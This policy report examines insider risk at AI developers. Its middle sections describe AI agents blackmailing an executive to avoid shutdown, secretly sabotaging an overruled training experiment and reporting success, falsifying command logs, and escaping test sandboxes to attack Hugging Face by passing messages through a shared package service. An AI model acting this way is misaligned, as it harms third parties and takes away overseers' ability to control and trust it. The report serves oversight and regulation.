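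In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after that year's theft of details about GPT-4. Many of the complaints Reuters describes were about the lack of least privilege in OpenAI's shared code repository.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was working. OpenAI also pointed to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, after some of the events in the article. Two of Reuters's sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems.

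Reuters relied mainly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's reply, as reported, doesn't deny that employees gave these warnings. One source also agreed with the company that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether management acted soon enough.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to tighten control of employees' access to sensitive information. Tighter control might have prevented the internal searches in the Alfozan case but would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. For that risk, RAND recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices, about once a month at level 3.

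### What internal security costs

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of competing AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. Larkfield can estimate part of the slowdown. If new restrictions take half an hour a day from each of the 200 people who work with the weights, the company loses 100 hours of work daily, the work of 12 or 13 full-time staff. A company that expects to lose its lead within months may find even that loss too great.

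People who accept the delays that strict controls cause argue that a company can make up lost time but can't take back stolen weights. At level 4, RAND would let the security team veto decisions about products and working practices, even commercially important ones. Its experts disagreed most about measures like this, which would seriously affect productivity and culture. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. People in either group could reasonably object to paying for level 5.

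*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a compromise in which companies would first apply stricter controls to the internal models that pose more risk than their public ones, such as versions without safeguards, and survey staff about how stricter rules would affect their work. Fewer people would have to work under the strictest controls, and the company could learn how much those controls hinder work before extending them. But the company would need a reliable list of its internal models, and it might never have tested some of them for dangerous abilities.

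NDTV notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Openness also helps with security, because if only five people at Larkfield can see a dataset, only those five can notice that somebody has poisoned it. RAND acknowledges that popular software for studying a model's internal computations needs full access to the weights, which its level 3 rules would forbid outside an isolated network. Testers use similar methods to look for backdoors, so a rule meant to prevent theft can also make it harder to detect tampering.

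Suspicion can fall unfairly on people from particular countries. Suppose 500 of Larkfield's innocent employees have close family in one country, and its monitoring system treats contact with that country as a warning sign. If the system wrongly flags 5% of them and 0.56% of everyone else, half of the 50 false alarms will involve these employees, who make up a tenth of the staff. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, so the company won't notice the difference unless it compares the two groups. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed. The official who ended it acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

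Nationality is a poor guide to who will become a spy. Two of RAND's examples, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were Americans who worked for US intelligence agencies. Supporters of closer checks can reply that some governments do put pressure on people through their families. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening their relatives. Two-party authorisation and traffic limits apply to everyone with access, so they don't require a company to guess whose loyalty is in doubt. Larkfield could also give employees a confidential way to report threats against their families, but employees are unlikely to use it if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat.

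Controls against leaks can also discourage whistleblowers, because a log that identifies a thief will also identify someone who copied a document for a regulator. RAND suggests warning staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even if it results from negligence. The warning may deter a thief, but it may also frighten an employee who has found evidence of wrongdoing and isn't sure what she may copy. After OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, he said in 2024 that his security memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

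At level 3 of RAND's plan, employees can report any security risk to the company's leaders. At level 4, employees who suspect illegitimate access to the weights also have instructions for reporting it outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Neither route is designed for an employee who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model. She would need a channel that the security team can't monitor and a written rule that lets her use it.

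## Is an AI agent with internal access an insider?

Suppose Larkfield gives an AI agent an account on its training machines. The agent can edit training code, start small runs and read their logs, much as a junior engineer can. If poisoned training examples later turn up under the agent's account, investigators will not be able to tell from the log entry alone how they got there.

An employee may have told the agent to add the examples. She is then the malicious insider and the agent is her tool, although it may have done in an evening what would have taken her a month. An outsider may instead have hidden instructions in a file the agent read, which is called prompt injection. This leaves Larkfield in much the same position as a hijacked employee account would. Or the agent may have exceeded its authority by adding the examples unprompted. Larkfield would then have no culprit to dismiss,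 and every other copy of the model might do the same thing.

One model can behave in more than one of these ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of a fictional founder. The founder was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In one simulation, the agent drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, then removed the payment from a list of assets when the founder called it outdated. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, the agent sent facts from his files to the company's lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on his figures. Many people would prefer the second outcome, but the agent had no authority to disclose the files, and its user could not have predicted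 how it would behave.

### Apollo's argument

In a memo, Pistillo and colleagues argue that US government agencies should treat AI models as insider risks. Three of the memo's four writers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They start from the government's definition of insider risk, which combines authorised access with an action that harms national security.

The first premise, that models now have an insider's access, is well supported. The US military runs models on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and staff can build agents there that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to look for exploitable weaknesses in software, so a model may also learn where the government's defences are weak.

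The second premise is that models can take harmful actions that nobody intended. In experiments, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Some have also lied about what they did or secretly obtained access to restricted tools. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models which do these things in adversarial tests will not necessarily do them when deployed.

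They conclude that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. They think the risk from models may even be higher, because most official insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person. An agency may therefore vet and monitor a clerk but not the model that reads the same documents.

The premises support including models in insider-risk programmes, and they apply more broadly than the argument requires. Because the definition covers unintended harm, an agent that sends a classified file to the wrong person by mistake qualifies even without a hidden goal, and so does a badly written backup program. An agent deserves more attention than a backup program because nobody has listed in advance everything it might do.

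An employee and a model may be capable of the same harm but differ greatly in how likely they are to cause it. The memo gives no rate for either, so the claim that the two risks are indistinguishable doesn't follow. The memo's first recommendation, to test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, is sensible, though Apollo itself does this kind of work.

### The blackmail experiments

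Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, published in June 2025. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company would shut the agent down at 5 p.m. that day. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude threatened to reveal the affair to several people, including the board, unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

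iAfrica gives rates of 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1. Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misunderstood the scenario. In an adjusted version, o3's rate was 9%.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. According to Fortune (2025), its researchers wrote that they had deliberately limited the models' options and forced a choice between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. The 96% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an office agent would blackmail someone. The tests still matter, as worst-case security tests do, because an employee who would blackmail her manager if cornered is a risk even if she is rarely cornered, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could try to create the situation.

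The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has seen no blackmail in this test from Claude Haiku 4.5 or later models. The company had added training material that explains the principles behind good behaviour, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well under stress. This worked better than showing the model examples of good behaviour alone. But a developer that has spent a year working on a well-known scenario should expect a good score on it, and that score is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in unpublished scenarios.

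Lynch and colleagues went looking for such situations, using the automated auditor Petri. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company was responsible for running a training experiment. It had objected that the experiment would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew consent, and the project lead had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Another model judged whether the agent had interfered and whether it had told the team. Some of the results were:

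| Model | Secret sabotage | Unauthorised change, disclosed to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In one run, Gemini disabled the central step of the experiment, let everything else finish normally, and reported success. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out. Larkfield's saboteur could hardly sabotage an experiment more effectively. The disclosed changes also broke the rules, but a team can reverse a change it knows about.

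The table doesn't reliably rank the models. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may suit other models less well. A model that showed no sabotage in 20 runs may still commit it occasionally. Anthropic staff took part in the study and published it on the company's blog, and Google competes with Anthropic. Still, these limitations don't account for 11 cases of secret sabotage in 20 runs.

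### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached real systems. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran. OpenAI had also left off the filters and other safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability.

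About 1,200 agents found that they could leave one another messages in the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found publicly exposed passwords and access keys belonging to Hugging Face users. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production worker systems, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

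The published accounts differ on the agents' goal. Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But the agents assumed in their messages that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into another company could not have raised their scores.

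The usual categories for human insiders don't fit these agents well. "Malicious" sounds odd because the agents had no grudge and no buyer for the data. "Careless" is no better, since several wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued.

Several parts of the test set-up failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198. METR says that many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The sandboxes also shared one package service, so a flaw in that service opened a way out of every sandbox.

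OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

Staff also had several chances to stop the tests earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
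|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the messages and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
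| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

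Most of that timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour around the attack, not the earlier incidents during training or the company's response. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

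At OpenAI, the agents were insiders in the ordinary sense, because the company had given them credentials for the package service and they went beyond what those credentials were for. To Hugging Face, they were outsiders using other people's credentials. A developer that gives agents internal access can therefore create an insider risk for itself and also expose other organizations to attacks from outside.

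Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing, according to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

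Larkfield can interview a job applicant a few times, whereas it can test an agent on 3,000 simulated tasks before giving it an account. If the agent behaves well in all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misconduct is 0.1%, a kind of figure that no background check provides. But if Larkfield's agents then carry out 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 incidents a day.

The figure also applies only to work that resembles the test. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. That is good for customers, but a clean result with one set of instructions is weak evidence about how the same model will behave with another.

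A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether recognition made a difference. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. People also behave better in interviews, but an employer can compare the interview with years of ordinary work. Most models are replaced within months, too soon to build up a similar record.

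Developers can record every command an agent gives and much of its written reasoning, which no employer could do with a person. Such records would have made Larkfield's poisoned examples far easier to trace. They help only if they are accurate and someone reads them in time. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, by making it look as though they had run a different command. All the cases were minor. Written reasoning can also leave out part of how a model reached its decision.

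The threat of prison does not deter an agent, but it may influence the company that runs one. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A developer can, however, stop a model from using what it has learned, whereas a dismissed engineer takes her know-how with her. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, including versions derived from it.

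The most important difference may be that copies of a model share their flaws. If one Larkfield employee in 1,000 is malicious, a second employee chosen to approve her request will almost certainly be honest, but a second copy of a flawed agent will have the same flaw. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it recognised that a step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The exchange resembled two-party authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to approve the step.

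Copies don't always act alike, because they receive different inputs and their outputs are partly random. Some agents left after writing that the attack was unethical, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that the vast majority of agents active in the exchange on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part in the attack.

### What an internal-use risk report would disclose

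Outsiders learned about OpenAI's test environment only because another company was attacked. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers report on such systems routinely, and argue with evidence why each new high-risk model is safe enough to use internally. The guide, published three months before the attack, considers misbehaving models and malicious staff separately. For each, it asks developers for evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

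| | AI models | Employees and contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at research and hacking; ability to recognise tests and hide reasoning | How much the internal model adds to what public models can do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behaviour when apparently unwatched; cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour | Vetting for high-risk jobs; security violations; how many people the company has flagged |
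| Opportunity | Permissions; how much code goes live without human review; what monitors miss | Number of people with each kind of access; logging; tests that simulate an insider |

A developer can argue today that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm, but the guide expects this argument to weaken as models improve. It expects evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is also the hardest of the three to measure. Models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims, and a trained foreign agent can pass a background check.

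The guide recommends sending the material on staff to regulators in a confidential annex, since a description of access rules and monitoring would help a malicious employee. It says the material on models is more suitable for a public summary, with some details removed because models might read it too. That precaution looks reasonable after the July attack, in which the agents found the published paper about ExploitGym and used it to plan how to deceive the scoring program. Larkfield's agents could find a detailed public account of how they are monitored in the same way.

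Such a report might have exposed the problem at OpenAI before July. The guide sets a deliberately low threshold for listing misbehaviour, which the incident in late May would have met. It also sets a 14-day deadline for updating the safety argument if a serious, unforeseen incident undermines it. If the 14 days began on 26 May, the update would have been due on 9 June, a month before the attack. If they began with the alert on 27 June, it would have been due on 11 July, the day agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Either deadline would have applied only if someone at OpenAI had recognised that the incident was serious, and the staff who saw the early signs did not get that message to the people who could have stopped the tests.

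## What do laws, standards and company commitments require?

No developer has to meet the proposed 14-day deadline for updating a safety argument. But developers of the most advanced models already have legal duties in the European Union and California, and will have them in New York from 1 January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to carry out and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It also requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't say what level is adequate.

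A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will then mainly check whether they follow it. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

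That chapter requires signatories to test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, using methods at least as good as those of the attackers they worry about. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

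Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list has to include insiders. The chapter counts theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat, so Larkfield would have to consider the AI agent on its training machines as well as its engineers. The measures against insiders include:

- background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights
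- training for staff in recognising and reporting insider threats
- sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- periodic integrity tests of staff

Signatories must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights and review access to them at least every six months. A company can substitute other measures if it explains how they achieve the same purpose. RAND recommends, from level 3 of its security plan, that a second person approve any copying of the weights, but none of the listed measures requires this.

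The security measures mostly protect weights, but the best-known insider cases involved other assets. Ding took engineering documents, and prosecutors say Alfozan recorded meetings. Larkfield could follow every measure on the list and still lose its research know-how through taken documents or recorded meetings.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €60 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

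The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright. The Commission has not named the companies it asked about security.

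Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* reports that the European Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These questions cover much of what an insider-risk investigator would want to know. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

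The Commission later questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about tests in which Claude broke into three organisations. It asked how many such incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

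Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. But Article 55 also covers risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will offer much less protection against misuse of unreleased models, which are available to employees but not to customers.

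Enforcement also depends on having enough specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely entirely on developers' results.

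### California, New York, Illinois and the White House

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

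California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for security testing or insider risk. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects that a company could admit to doing almost nothing about a risk and still comply. A company that promises more must keep its promise or publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law doesn't require audits, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

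SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If Larkfield's engineer sold a copy of the weights to a competitor and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger this requirement. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

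It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count under California law, since it caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. It might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it and requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer cannot punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with authority to investigate. It must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. This part of the law would not protect an employee who reported a danger only to an outside evaluator such as METR, because outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients.

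New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that required reasonable safety and cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which California's law does not.

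President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

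### What the standards ask for

NIST's guidance is more specific than the American laws, but it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is final, but it describes attacks and defences without setting requirements. Its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, also final, recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorised access or changes, and checking the data for poisoning before training.

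NIST is also writing security overlays, which select and adapt controls from its general catalogue for particular uses of AI. The catalogue is final and already includes penetration tests, separation of duties and an insider-threat programme. NIST proposed the overlays in a concept paper in August 2025, for uses that include AI agents and model development. It has been publishing them as drafts for comment, so a company that claims to follow them should say which draft it used.

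The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government wrote it as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The code covers risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

### What the companies promise

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now gives some of them legal force. A company can still easily change its framework, as Anthropic has done.

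Anthropic used to assign its models AI Safety Levels, each with its own security standard. In March 2025, the ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop attackers including the company's own employees. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, a category it defines broadly, from that requirement. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic could not stop such insiders, the new wording was more accurate, but the company had also lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. Under SB 53, Anthropic could make the same change today and would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

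Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. One goal is to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for harmful behaviour by people or models. That could help detect insider threats, but the company does not treat the roadmap's goals as firm commitments. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders still applied in its August report.

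OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. The controls include least privilege and regular checks by outside auditors. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends roughly RAND security level 2 for models that could help significantly with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. RAND doesn't claim that level 2 stops insiders, so a model could be dangerous enough to need extra security under the framework but not a defence against Google's own staff.

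| Instrument | Security testing | Insiders | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code, enforceable since August 2026 | Adversarial tests, usually with outside evaluators | Background checks, data checks, sandboxes, integrity tests | AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible recall |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Company describes its own approach | Company describes how it protects unreleased weights | Attorney general; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
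| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord, September 2026 | General promise of internal controls | The same general promise | External auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
| NIST guidance, partly final | Penetration tests and data checks | Separation of duties, insider-threat programme | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | No penalty of its own |
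| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Results in regular risk reports | Sophisticated insiders excluded from claims of protection | Outside experts in some cases | Company decides, subject to state law |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Tests of safeguards before release | Least privilege | Outside auditors | Company decides, subject to state law |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Protection from RAND level 3 upwards | Mainly the company | Company decides, subject to state law |

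### Can anyone outside check a security claim?

A customer who reads that Larkfield "limits access to its weights" can't tell whether 20 people have access or 2,000. The company has a financial reason to describe weak controls generously, and SB 53 lets it redact whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the public sees only the redacted version. Readers of Anthropic's August report had much the same problem, because the company withheld caveats from it.

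Companies can fairly withhold details that would help a thief, but this doesn't justify withholding every test result. If Larkfield announced that its alarm sounds when someone transfers more than 10 gigabytes a day, an engineer could avoid the alarm by taking nine. Larkfield could instead report that testers with an engineer's account spent two weeks trying to remove a terabyte of dummy data and failed, without saying which control stopped them. Publication is harder to justify when the testers succeeded, because reporting that before the weakness is fixed would invite a real attempt. But if companies may publish only when they choose, readers will mostly hear about tests in which the attackers failed.

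In a confidential audit, an outside auditor sees the thresholds, logs and failed tests, then publishes a verdict without the sensitive details. The verdict is useful only if it includes which attackers the auditor considered, which systems the auditor examined, and the date, since controls change. If an auditor samples 30 of the 200 Larkfield accounts that can read the weights and finds no unnecessary permissions, as many as 17 of the 200 could still have them, at 95% confidence.

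Auditors may also lack independence. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom could profit from auditing work, recommend common protocols for auditing AI companies. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one that is too strict, so it would be safer for a regulator to choose the auditor. Outside testers and auditors also make mistakes. According to KultureGeek, Claude reached the internet and broke into the three organisations after a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner.

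The EU already has part of such a system. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and security measures, without redactions unless national-security law requires them. The office can compare the report's claims with confidential evidence, but most of that evidence comes from the developer. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview staff for certain AI systems, but for general-purpose models it describes requests for documents and evaluations of the model. Neither the documents nor the evaluations would establish whether a Larkfield administrator acting alone can copy the weights.

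The Code also lets signatories delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by no more than 30 working days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. Security auditors could work under a similar rule and report any failure to the regulator immediately. Larkfield would then have about six weeks to fix the problem before the public heard of it.
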